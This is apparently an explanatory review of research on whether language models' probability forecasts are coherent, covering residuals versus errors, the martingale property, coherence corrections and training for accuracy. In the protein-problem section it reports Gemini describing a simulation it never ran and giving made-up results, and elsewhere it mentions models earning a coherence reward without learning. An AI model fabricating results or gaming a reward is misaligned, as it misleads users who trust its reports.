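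The mean residual covers 90 problems and ignores sign. The persistent residual and the noise come from a smaller set of problems that Potash asked in all three wordings, and both give extra weight to large values. This is how DeepSeek's persistent residual can exceed its mean residual, since DeepSeek is almost exactly coherent on most problems and consistently wrong on a few.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise, but different persistent residuals. Noise alone would typically put GLM's averages over three wordings 0.31 from zero, and they are about 0.33 away. It would put Gemini's 0.29 from zero, but they are about 0.40 away. Potash concludes that GLM's contradictions are mostly instability, which repeated sampling would reduce, while Gemini's judgements are themselves inconsistent.

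The evidence for Gemini is reasonably good, since its interval excludes zero. The contrast with GLM is less certain because the two intervals overlap a lot, so GLM could be nearly as inconsistent as Gemini. Noise also makes up about three quarters of the variance in Gemini's residuals, so asking again should help there too, though it can't remove the remaining variance. The models answered each wording only once, so "noise" here includes both random variation and the effects of wording.

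The cause of a contradiction may not matter much when a user is deciding whether to distrust a single answer, because an answer that is off by chance is still off. It matters more when the user is deciding what to do next. Averaging several answers will help if the contradiction is noise, but if it remains after averaging, the user needs another source of information.

### No common direction

The direction of the persistent contradictions varies by model. On average, Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 above the answers derived from the parts and DeepSeek's were 0.08 above, while Gemini's were 0.11 below. The differences were larger on HoVer problems, where Haiku's reached +0.22 when every number was given and Gemini's reached −0.32 when none was. A positive difference on these problems could mean that the model overestimates conjunctions, as in the Linda problem, but Gemini's result shows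 that not all models do this.

Within most models, too, the residuals vary from problem to problem much more than their average differs from zero, so subtracting a fixed amount from every direct answer would correct little.

Potash also suggests that the failures come from each model's training and not from a heuristic that the models share. The lack of a common direction is weak evidence for this, because a shared heuristic can produce residuals of both signs. For example, a model might pull every answer towards 50% by reporting 0.8 times the true probability plus 10 points. On the textile plant problem, it would answer 34.6% directly and 33.5% from the parts, for a residual of +0.05. If the *Gazette* had a 74.2% chance of being careful instead of 25.8%, the same pull would give a residual of −0.05. Checking whether different models have residuals of the same sign on the same problems would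 be more informative.

### Larger contradictions, larger errors

Errors grow with residuals in every model. The table shows the average error, measured as the distance in log-odds between the direct answer and the exact probability, with the number of cases in brackets. Each HoVer problem counts as two cases because it tests the rule in two ways.

| Model | Rank correlation of residual and error | Error where the residual is at most 0.1 | Error where it exceeds 0.5 | Ratio |
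|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 (94) | 0.56 (2) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 (91) | 0.65 (4) | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 (91) | 0.75 (16) | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 (73) | 1.15 (20) | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 (63) | 1.68 (25) | 4.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 (59) | 0.85 (26) | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 (53) | 0.89 (32) | 2.6 |

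With correlations of this size, if we pick two answers from the same model at random, the one with the larger residual is less accurate about 64% to 72% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped data. For probabilities near 50%, GLM's average error is about 5 percentage points where it is coherent and 20 where it contradicts itself badly.

Contradictions are less helpful for finding a model's mistakes when the model rarely contradicts itself. GLM has a residual above 0.5 in 26 of its 130 cases, and that fifth of the cases accounts for about 41% of its total error, so a user who could check only a fifth of GLM's answers would do well to start there. GPT-6.1 Sol has only two such cases, which account for less than 3% of its error. About half of its error is in cases where the residual is at most 0.1.

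Simply checking whether the probabilities for a set of alternatives added up to 100% would have caught very little, because they nearly always came close. The amount of reasoning isn't a good substitute for testing coherence either. GPT and Opus, the two most coherent models, used about 400 and 500 tokens (chunks of text) of reasoning per answer, compared with about 16,900 for DeepSeek. When Potash compared wordings of the same question within a model, the answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. He didn't instruct the models to reason for longer, so we can't tell how that would affect their coherence.

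### How much of this link is automatic?

Residuals and errors must be linked to some extent, because the residual, like the gap in a complement pair, can't exceed the sum of the two answers' errors.

This alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the residual and the direct answer's error if the errors by the two routes were independent, bell-shaped and equally large on average, and if no problem were harder than another. Haiku's correlation of 0.40 is barely above that, although GPT's 0.62 is clearly higher. The two routes probably share some of their errors, which would weaken the automatic link because shared errors cancel out of the residual.

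The residual is still useful as a warning, because answers that contradict each other can't all be right. For the same reason, a positive correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy is expected and isn't evidence of a deeper connection between them.

Difficulty is a bigger problem for the claim. Across all the models, the average error of the direct answer was 0.09 when the problem gave every number and 0.69 when it used words like "usually" and "rarely". Residuals were also larger on the problems that used words. Anyone can see which kind of problem they have, so they don't need to find a contradiction to know that an answer based on such words is less certain.

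This difference could produce a strong correlation even if residuals were unrelated to errors within each kind of problem. Of the 130 cases, 50 give every number and 80 use words. If every case with numbers had a smaller residual and a smaller error than every case with words, and the two measures were unrelated within each kind, the rank correlation would be 0.71, higher than any of the seven in the table. The two kinds overlap in practice, so difficulty probably explains only part of the result, but we can't tell how much from the published correlations, which pool all the cases. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for each kind of problem. Andrews and Sarkar take a similar precaution with stock forecasts, where answers to questions that link more days are more incoherent. They consider their results easier to interpret when the questions being compared cover the same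 number of days.

The problems in words also contain an error that the residual can't detect. If a model always takes "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden number is 85%, it will be wrong by both routes, but the two answers will still agree.

The sample is even smaller than its 130 cases suggest. The two cases from each HoVer problem share one direct answer, so an error in that answer counts twice. There are only 90 different direct answers per model, and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every case as separate.

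### Would this work for real forecasts?

In these problems, the prompt contains everything the model needs, but someone forecasting an election or a war has to decide what evidence matters and may lack an important fact. An assumption that distorts a direct forecast will often distort the forecasts of its parts too, so the residual can be small even when the error is large. Potash also kept the exact probabilities between 10% and 90%, while many real questions are about unlikely events. So the correlations could easily be lower for open forecasts, and nobody can calculate them for a given set of forecasts until the outcomes are known.

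Some evidence comes from ordinary reasoning tasks. *Operadic consistency* (2026) compares a model's direct answer with the answer it reaches by solving sub-questions and substituting the results. It tested seventeen models on five benchmarks, including mathematics word problems and questions that require combining several facts. Agreement between the two answers was a strong signal that an answer was correct. Agreement is probably weaker evidence in forecasting, because two poor forecasts can easily both be near 30%, whereas two faulty calculations will rarely produce the same wrong number by chance.

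### Which answer should a user trust?

Knowing that two answers conflict isn't enough to decide which to use. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) raises this problem with forecasts meant to guide decisions. For example, a model might give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

A model's direct answer is sometimes wrong even though its answers about the parts of the problem are right. One problem in *Latent Coherence* describes 300 batteries from two production lines and asks how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. Of the 196 batteries that technicians charged slowly, 132 (67.35%) kept most of their capacity. This figure is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, whose slow-charged batteries lasted better. Weighting each line's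 rate by its share of all 300 batteries gives the correct answer, 60.5%. DeepSeek answered every question about the parts correctly, and these answers imply 60.5%, but its direct answer was 67.35%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

In general, though, breaking a question into parts didn't help. The answer from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 39% to 49% of the 130 cases, depending on the model. Using the parts lowered the average error only for Gemini, GPT and Grok, and by no more than 0.07. Where the two answers conflicted badly, which one was more accurate depended on the model. This table leaves out GPT and Opus, which had too few such cases.

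| Model | Cases | Error of the direct answer | Error from the parts | Parts closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

DeepSeek's parts failed mainly because of poor estimates of the hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful. Its estimates of what would follow from each possibility were better. Potash concludes that the right route depends on the model, and the difference between Gemini and Haiku supports this. The evidence about which route suits a particular model is weaker. Gemini's parts were closer in 16 of 25 cases, and 25 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. A user also can't tell which route suits a new model without testing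 it on problems with known answers, which a coherence test was supposed to avoid.

### Whole populations and their parts

Adding up the parts did better when models estimated facts about groups of people. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) split a population in two and kept splitting each part until they had many small subgroups. They asked models about each subgroup, weighted each answer by the subgroup's share of the population, and added up the results. They then compared the totals from coarser and finer splits with one another and with a direct estimate.

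The rule of total probability requires a model's direct estimate for a whole population to agree with the totals built from its estimates for subgroups, and the models widely broke this rule. When the models answered as people from particular subgroups, the totals built from finer subgroups often matched human data better than the direct estimates did. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* calls this the "macro fallacy". The pattern held across different ways of splitting the population and different tasks, and "implicit prompting" recovered part of the advantage.

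Wolf and colleagues infer that models have information about the subgroups but don't reliably use it in their overall estimates. That is plausible, but averaging could also account for some of the gain in accuracy. If sixteen equal subgroups each have an independent error of about ten points, the error of the total is only about 2.5 points. Averaging sixteen reworded estimates for the whole population would show how much of the gain comes from having more answers. Averaging could also help explain why the parts did worse in Potash's test, where most problems had only two or three parts and the model also had to guess their weights.

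Another study of opinion surveys found that a model was more accurate when it described a whole population's answers in a single reply than when it answered as one imaginary person at a time and the researchers added up the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests both methods on 100 questions that Americans answered in Pew Research Center surveys. About 46% of the imaginary people's answers would have had to change to match the real survey. Describing the population was more accurate in every population the researchers could check, and it was still more accurate on the 25 questions where the descriptions were worst.

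The two findings may not conflict, because the result depends on what the model provides for each subgroup. Most of the imaginary people gave the same answer every time. If 60% of every subgroup favours a policy and the model always gives the subgroup's most common answer, the total will be 100% in favour. If the model instead correctly estimates the percentage in each subgroup, the total will be 60%. Splitting a population into subgroups can help or hurt, depending on whether each answer reflects the disagreement within its subgroup.

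The survey result also shows that a contradiction can cast doubt on the more accurate of two answers. Across the 100 questions, the errors of the two routes were essentially uncorrelated (correlation 0.008), and the imaginary people's answers were usually much further from the truth than the model's description of the whole population. A large gap between the routes would mostly have reflected errors in the imaginary people's answers and been a poor reason to distrust the description.

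## Can predictable changes in a model's probabilities reveal bias?

Predictable changes in a model's probabilities can reveal bias, but they are easier to find than to interpret. If we can predict which way new evidence will move a model's probability before the model sees that evidence, its current probability is inconsistent with its later ones. The pattern of changes across many questions can also suggest a particular bias, such as sticking to a first impression, which the sum of the probabilities for an event and its complement can't do. But noise, selective evidence and how researchers measure beliefs can all create or hide such a pattern, and a model that ignores evidence completely shows no pattern.

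### The rule for beliefs over time

Suppose that, the day before a new poll, a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning. A good poll would raise the forecast to 80%, a bad one would lower it to 40%, and the two are equally likely. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts is therefore 60%, the same as today's forecast.

Suppose a poll due tomorrow is equally likely to be good or bad. A good result would raise the forecast to 90%, and a bad one would lower it to 50%. The forecaster should expect tomorrow's forecast to average 70%, so today's forecast should already be 70%.

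Under this rule, which statisticians call the martingale property, a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals the present one. The rule applies the law of total probability to changes over time. For example, a forecaster whose probability is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.5 should now be at 0.7, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The ExpEvidence check tests the same equation with questions about both possible results before either is known.

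Only one of the two polls happens, and a single jump from 60% to 90% doesn't break the rule. A tester therefore needs many questions, or many runs of the same question. The rule also concerns the average over the evidence the forecaster expects. If good polls turn out to be more common than the forecaster expected, the forecasts will rise on average even though they were coherent. So a test that uses real news measures the forecaster's errors about the world as well as its contradictions.

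### When the only new evidence is the model's own answers

The cleanest tests give the model no outside evidence. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to make up the other 50. The invented patients contain no information about the drug. If the model's prediction for the next patient changes on average after it has invented some, the change comes only from the model's own output. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

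Falck and colleagues tested models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 on simple data, including coin flips and numbers drawn from a bell curve. After seeing 50 flips, most models stayed close to a rational reference while generating 25 more, but they drifted more often when generating 100. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the rule. The researchers concentrated on short sequences because small errors add up over long ones. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply that sensitivity to the order of the data is a matter of degree and doesn't refute the Bayesian account.

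Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly in one conversation, with its earlier answers kept in the context, and calculated the probability of each option from the model's token probabilities. On one commonsense question, these probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

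The researchers found two ways to reduce the drift. One is to start the conversation with a few "seed" answers that the model gave when asked the question normally. The other is to train the model with a self-consistency loss:

loss = −Σ (later probability of option a) × log(earlier probability of option a)

The sum is over the options. "Earlier" and "later" are the model's average probabilities for two future answers, at most six answers ahead. Training holds the later probabilities fixed and moves the earlier ones towards them, so the model learns to start with the probabilities it would have ended up with.

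A model's beliefs may become less accurate as they drift. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time after a long unseeded run, which gives the drift time to settle. With five seed answers, it was right 78% of the time again. The trained model drifted much less, but its calibration improved only in some settings. On the same benchmark, its average calibration error was 6.7 points with five seeds and 11.4 with one, compared with 10.7 for the original model asked once. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

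### From drift to slope

Drift on one question shows which answer gained, but a bias should leave a pattern across questions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall as a model reasons. They fit a straight line:

change in probability = β₁ × prior + β₀ + error

The prior is the probability before the change, and the slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero at every starting point, so the line is flat. He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as "belief entrenchment", a systematic tendency to update in favour of the view one already holds. A negative slope means extreme probabilities fall back towards the middle, as they would if the forecaster had earlier reacted too strongly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*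 (2026) calls this pattern "over-reaction".

Here are five hypothetical models, each with three questions that start at 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Model | 20% becomes | 50% becomes | 80% becomes | Average change | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digs in | 15% | 50% | 85% | 0 | +0.17 |
| Falls back | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0 | −0.17 |
| Drifts towards "yes" | 30% | 60% | 90% | +10 | 0 |
| Rises faster from higher up | 22% | 55% | 88% | +5 | +0.10 |
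| Never changes | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The slope distinguishes the first two models. Complement pairs could not do this, because both models could give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to exactly 100% throughout.

The other three rows show what the slope doesn't measure. The third model breaks the martingale property on every question, just like the forecaster who should have said 70%, but its slope is zero. Reporting the average change too would reveal this. The fourth model has a positive slope even though its 20% forecast rose, against its initial leaning, so a positive slope only means entrenchment if low probabilities fall.

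The last row shows the most serious problem. He and colleagues say that a higher score indicates weaker responsiveness to new information, but a model that never updates its probabilities gets a perfect score of zero. Treating all evidence as irrelevant is consistent, so never updating is a coherent bias. A model whose probabilities always move half as far as they should, in both directions, would also have an expected slope of zero for any single update.

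Economists have a related measure that deals with the fourth row more directly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the squared change in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. In the first poll example, the movement is 0.2² = 0.04 either way, and uncertainty falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.20. In the second, the average movement is 0.05, but uncertainty falls by 0.07 on average. Average movement minus the average fall in uncertainty equals the average change in probability times (1 − 2p), where p is the starting probability. This difference is negative when beliefs tend to move away from 50% and positive when they tend to move towards it. It is still zero for a model whose probabilities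 never change.

### What He and colleagues found

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. The models worked on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. In some runs they had no special instructions, and in others the researchers told them to doubt their first opinion or to argue only for it.

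With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. This table averages the published scores over the six models.

| Subject | No instruction | Told to doubt its view | Told to argue only for its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The effects are small for any one step. The overall forecasting average of 0.037 means that a forecast at 80% tends to rise about two points more per step than a forecast at 20%. Over a long chain of reasoning, these differences could add up.

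If the score measures entrenchment, a model told to argue only for its existing view should score much higher. In forecasting, this instruction doubled the average score, as expected. It barely changed the average for ChangeMyView, and for paper acceptance the average fell to about zero, with significantly negative scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. (The paper reports an overall average of 0.086 for paper acceptance, but the scores in its table average 0.057 unless the minus signs are ignored.) Debate removed the pattern in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

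He and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy. Each data point was a combination of one model, one instruction and one way of reasoning, tested on more than 100 questions. In forecasting, combinations with larger scores had worse Brier scores, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and instructions. The evidence is unclear for paper acceptance. A figure caption reports a positive correlation in all setups, but the limitations section says the study doesn't demonstrate one for paper acceptance.

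This test used the size of the score and ignored its sign, so the study doesn't show whether entrenchment and over-reaction harm accuracy differently. Ignoring the sign made no difference for step-by-step forecasting, where all 18 scores were positive. The forecasts were also poor. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. According to He and colleagues, forecasts with a score of zero had a Brier score only slightly better than that, and forecasts with a score of 0.04 had a worse one. When forecasts contain so little information, almost any move away from 50% makes them less accurate, but better forecasters might benefit from the same moves.

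For example, suppose a model's first answers are too cautious. It gives 26% to events with a true chance of 20%, and 74% to events with a true chance of 80%. If reasoning then moves its answers to exactly 20% and 80%, its Martingale Score is +0.25, far above any average in the table, even though the reasoning has removed all its error. The violation of the martingale property does reveal a problem, but the problem is in the first answers, so "entrenchment" would be the wrong name for it.

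### Whose beliefs, and how well measured?

He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and assign a probability to every step, rather than asking the models for their own probabilities. The published instructions call for GPT-4o's own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", along with its initial belief. So the score may partly reflect changes in GPT-4o's beliefs as it reads, not only changes in the tested model's.

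The instructions also show the judge all the steps at once. It is supposed to rate each step using only what came before, but knowing the ending could influence its earlier ratings. Suppose a rational reasoner starts at 50% and moves to either 70% or 30%. A judge who has seen the ending might rate the start as 54% in the first case and 46% in the second. Starting ratings would then be higher before rises than before falls, which looks like entrenchment. If the judge shifts each starting rating by a fifth of the later change, as in this example, and starting points have a standard deviation of 25 points, the slope is about 0.025 when the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points and about 0.10 when it is 20 points. Most of the averages in the table fall within that range.

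He et al. compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. The judges broadly agree about which claims are likely, but these correlations are weaker evidence about changes of a point or two. Judges who all see the ending could also share the same hindsight bias.

Random noise has the opposite effect. If a prior is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, so noise in the prior pushes the slope down:

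slope from noise alone = −(noise variance) / (variance of true priors + noise variance)

If true priors have a standard deviation of 25 points and the noise is 5 points, noise alone gives a slope of −25 / 650, or about −0.04. Noise of 10 points gives −0.14. Ordinary noise therefore can't explain the positive scores, and it may have hidden some entrenchment. But it could easily make a rational model appear to over-react. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tests how noise affects a rational actor's score. A simple remedy is to measure the prior twice, using one reading to predict the change and the other to calculate it, so that independent errors no longer create a slope.

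Selective evidence can produce predictable changes too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a large earthquake will hit a region within a year, with the risk constant throughout. After six months without one, the forecast should fall to about 23%. If the earthquake happens, the forecast rises to 100%, and the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is still 40%. But a tester who follows only the questions that remain open will see forecasts fall repeatedly and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster started too high.

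A search tool could create a slope in a similar way. If a model at 80% looks for articles that support "yes" and a model at 20% looks for articles that support "no", both will probably find some and move further apart. The fault may lie in the search rather than in how the model weighs what it finds. This doesn't affect He and colleagues' step-by-step forecasts, because the models had only their own reasoning, but it would affect a test of forecasting agents that read the news.

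Other tests check whether the change fits the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) takes the probabilities a model assigns to a piece of evidence under two rival hypotheses, calculates from them how far the model's beliefs should move, and correlates this with how far they do move. The test doesn't require known outcomes, and a model that ignored the evidence couldn't do well on it. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares the direction and size of models' updates with those of human forecasters, so it requires a human forecast for every question.

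### Do coherent models update well?

A model could give coherent probabilities at every moment and still update them incorrectly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested both abilities in *From Prompts to Posteriors* but don't report whether one predicts the other.

The coherence test used 30 scenarios based on questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench: ten complement pairs, ten paraphrases, and ten series of nested events. In one series, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every model and rule. When the questions were asked in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

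The first figure probably overstates the models' incoherence, because even tiny deviations counted as violations and the models answered at a temperature that allows some random variation. At least one complement pair is also faulty. One question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the other is whether he will still hold the job on 1 January. If he resigned before then, the answer to both would be no.

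To test how models update their probabilities, Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave models the starting probabilities, the exact distribution of each protein's properties, and the results of laboratory tests, which together determine a single correct answer. In one case with four equally likely proteins, the correct probabilities after one test were 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, but gave exactly the correct figures when it reasoned. Across the simpler problems, models that could reason came close to the correct answers, while all five models tested without reasoning were far off.

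The two abilities seem to go together in one sense, since Gemma with reasoning did well on both tests and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode, did worse on both. But the coherence test covered only three models, and the pattern could simply mean that newer models with reasoning are better at most things.

A harder version of the protein problem shows that probabilities can add up to 100% and still be wrong. The calculation requires a computer simulation, and Gemini initially had no way to run one. In one case it described a simulation it hadn't run and reported made-up results, giving an 84.7% chance to a protein whose correct probability was about 26%. Its four probabilities added up to exactly 100%. Once it could run code, it gave the protein 26.6%.

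Problems like these would also be a good test of the Martingale Score. Because the correct probability after each result is known, researchers could check whether a positive slope comes from models giving too much weight to their earlier beliefs or from first answers that were too cautious.

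## Does making a model more coherent make it more accurate?

Making a model more coherent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried four ways of removing contradictions from GPT-4o-mini's answers; two made its forecasts more accurate and two made them less accurate. There is better evidence that improving accuracy improves coherence, since a model that learned from the outcomes of real events also became more coherent. Several researchers want to reward coherence directly during training, but a model could earn that reward without learning anything about the world.

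More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but this may be because more capable models are better at both. A stronger test than comparing models is to make one model more coherent and change nothing else, so that differences in general ability can't explain any change in its accuracy. This is difficult because most methods for removing contradictions involve asking the model extra questions, and averaging more answers can improve a forecast even if coherence has no effect.

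### Correcting a forecast with related questions

Paleka and colleagues built a tool called ArbitrageForecaster, which turns their measure of incoherence into a method of correction. To answer a question, it goes through four steps:

1. It generates one or more related questions, such as a paraphrase or a negation.
2. It asks the model each question separately.
3. It finds the coherent set of answers that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers.
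4. It returns the new answer to the original question and discards the others.

Suppose the model gives an event a 50% chance, but 60% when the question is paraphrased. The tool averages the two answers in log-odds and returns the result, about 55%.

The corrected answers can still contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The tool uses the second answer to correct the first to about 55%, and the third to correct the second to about 65%. The corrected answers are still ten points apart because the tool compares each question only with its own paraphrase.

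Repeating the process helps. In a second round, the tool corrects its own corrected answers, so the forecast for the original question draws on three wordings and comes to about 60%. After several rounds, two neighbouring wordings share most of the answers behind them, and the gap between them usually shrinks. Paleka and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero if the model's answers to successive paraphrases converge. If each paraphrase kept raising the log-odds by the same amount, the gap would never close. This is less of a problem for negation, since negating a question twice gives almost the original question.

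Repeating the checks quickly becomes expensive. Applying all ten once takes 49 model calls per question, or about two cents with GPT-4o-mini. Four rounds would take 49⁴ calls, nearly six million, and cost about $2,500 per question. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only Negation, Paraphrase, the two together, and ExpEvidence. ExpEvidence compares the chance of an event with the average of its chances given each answer to a second question, and each "round" used a new second question.

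### What happened to accuracy

The table shows the results on the questions written from news articles. Lower is better throughout.

| Correction | Score on the corrected check, before and after four rounds | Average over all ten checks after four rounds | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
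| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 to 0.003, and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Each correction made the model much more coherent on the check it used. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains don't reliably carry over to other checks or to accuracy. That is fair for the four corrections together, but ExpEvidence lowered the average violation on all ten checks and also improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had predicted this result, although they don't consider the evidence for it clear.

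The gains from Paraphrase and ExpEvidence could come from averaging. The Paraphrase correction averages the answers to several wordings of a question, which would reduce noise whether or not coherence matters. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the first round, and later rounds made the answers more coherent but no more accurate. For ExpEvidence, Paleka and colleagues suggest a comparison with a model that reasons about the same related questions before it answers. If that model did just as well, the gain would come from considering more evidence, not from enforcing the rule.

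Negation made accuracy worse because the tool mixed good answers with poor ones. For a simple average to raise the overall Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204, the forecasts implied by the negated questions would have to score at least 0.223, which is not much better than answering 50% to everything. This figure is approximate because the tool averages log-odds. The result is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score for a group of answers but not a better answer to the original question.

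After four rounds of the Negation correction, the model did better on five of the ten checks and worse on the other five. Those last five are the only checks that include a question about a combination of events, such as "A and B" or "B but not A". On the And check, for instance, failures rose from 20% to 65%.

One possible reason is that models confuse "not both" with "neither". Suppose A and B are unrelated and each has a 30% chance. The chance of both is 9%, so the chance of "not both" is 91%, but the chance of neither is 49%. If a model gives 9% for both and 49% for "not both", the tool would treat the 49% as a 51% chance of both and raise the forecast from 9% to about 24%. The corrected answers would then break the rule for conditional probability. Reading a sample of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning on these questions would show whether it makes this mistake.

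The score on the corrected check improved in all four cases, so it couldn't be used to tell whether accuracy had improved. The average score over all ten checks was more informative. It rose with Negation, when the forecasts became less accurate, and fell with Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, when they became more accurate. But it hardly changed with Negation and Paraphrase together, even though accuracy fell. Four corrections to one model are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest judging a correction by checks it didn't use.

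### Does pooling explain the better results with people?

Coherence has been more useful for improving the forecasts of groups of people. Fan, Budescu and colleagues found that giving more weight to a group's more coherent members made its average judgement more accurate. Groups can use coherence in two ways, and a single model benefits less from both.

One method is to adjust each person's answers until they are coherent, then average across people. Suppose 25 people each estimate the chance of an event and of its complement, with independent errors of about ten percentage points in every answer. If we average only their answers about the event, the typical error is two points. If we first move each person's two answers to the nearest coherent pair, it falls to 1.4 points. Adding another 25 people would give the same improvement, since the adjustment uses each person's answer about the complement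 as a second estimate of the event. If everyone overestimated the event by ten points and underestimated its complement by ten, that shared error would remain in full.

The other way is to give coherent people more weight, which can help a lot if some judges are much better than others. Suppose a careful judge is typically off by five points and a careless one by 15, and their errors are independent. The simple average of their answers is typically off by 7.9 points. Putting 90% of the weight on the careful judge reduces this to 4.7. We can guess who is careful without knowing any outcomes, because the sum of the careless judge's answers for an event and its complement will usually be about three times as far from 100%.

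A single model is only one judge. Its answers to different wordings may vary, but they come from the same training and probably share the same mistakes. Repeating a question may add very little, since GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answers when asked Andrews and Sarkar's questions again. So pooling probably explains much of the difference between people and models.

Pooling can't explain all of it, since ArbitrageForecaster also pools answers. ArbitrageForecaster had trouble with Negation because it gave a bad answer as much weight as a good one. A person's contradictions across many questions can show that they are a careless judge, but a gap between two answers from one model doesn't show which answer deserves more weight.

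Combining forecasts from several models and giving the more coherent ones more weight would be closer to what the human studies did. Stock returns would be a poor test of this, because Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models were so similar in accuracy that even using only the best one could improve the forecasts very little.

### Training for accuracy

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to forecast and then measured its coherence. They used about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles published up to April 2025. A later question made by the same method asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The forecaster, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had to name an answer and state the probability q that it was right. It then received this score:

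- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right
- −q² if the answer was wrong

If a model assigns probability q to its answer, and the true chance that the answer is right is p, the average score is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model scores 0.36 on average if it assigns 60% and 0.35 if it assigns 70%. When q equals p, the average score is p², so choosing the most likely answer also raises the score.

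Chandak and colleagues found that this score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, so the model gains little by making it. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse, presumably because the stated probability then had no effect on the reward. They combined the two rewards. If a correct answer earned one extra point, for example, the 5% guess would be worth 0.0525 on average.

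During training, the model answered each question several times, and the method reinforced the answers that scored above the average for that question. On events from May to August 2025, the trained model rivalled much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration. Chandak and colleagues also report large improvements on the coherence checks about 2028 events from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. The reward did not measure coherence, so training gave the model no incentive to game those checks.

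This shows that training for accuracy can increase coherence. We should expect this, because answers that are close to the truth can't contradict each other by much.

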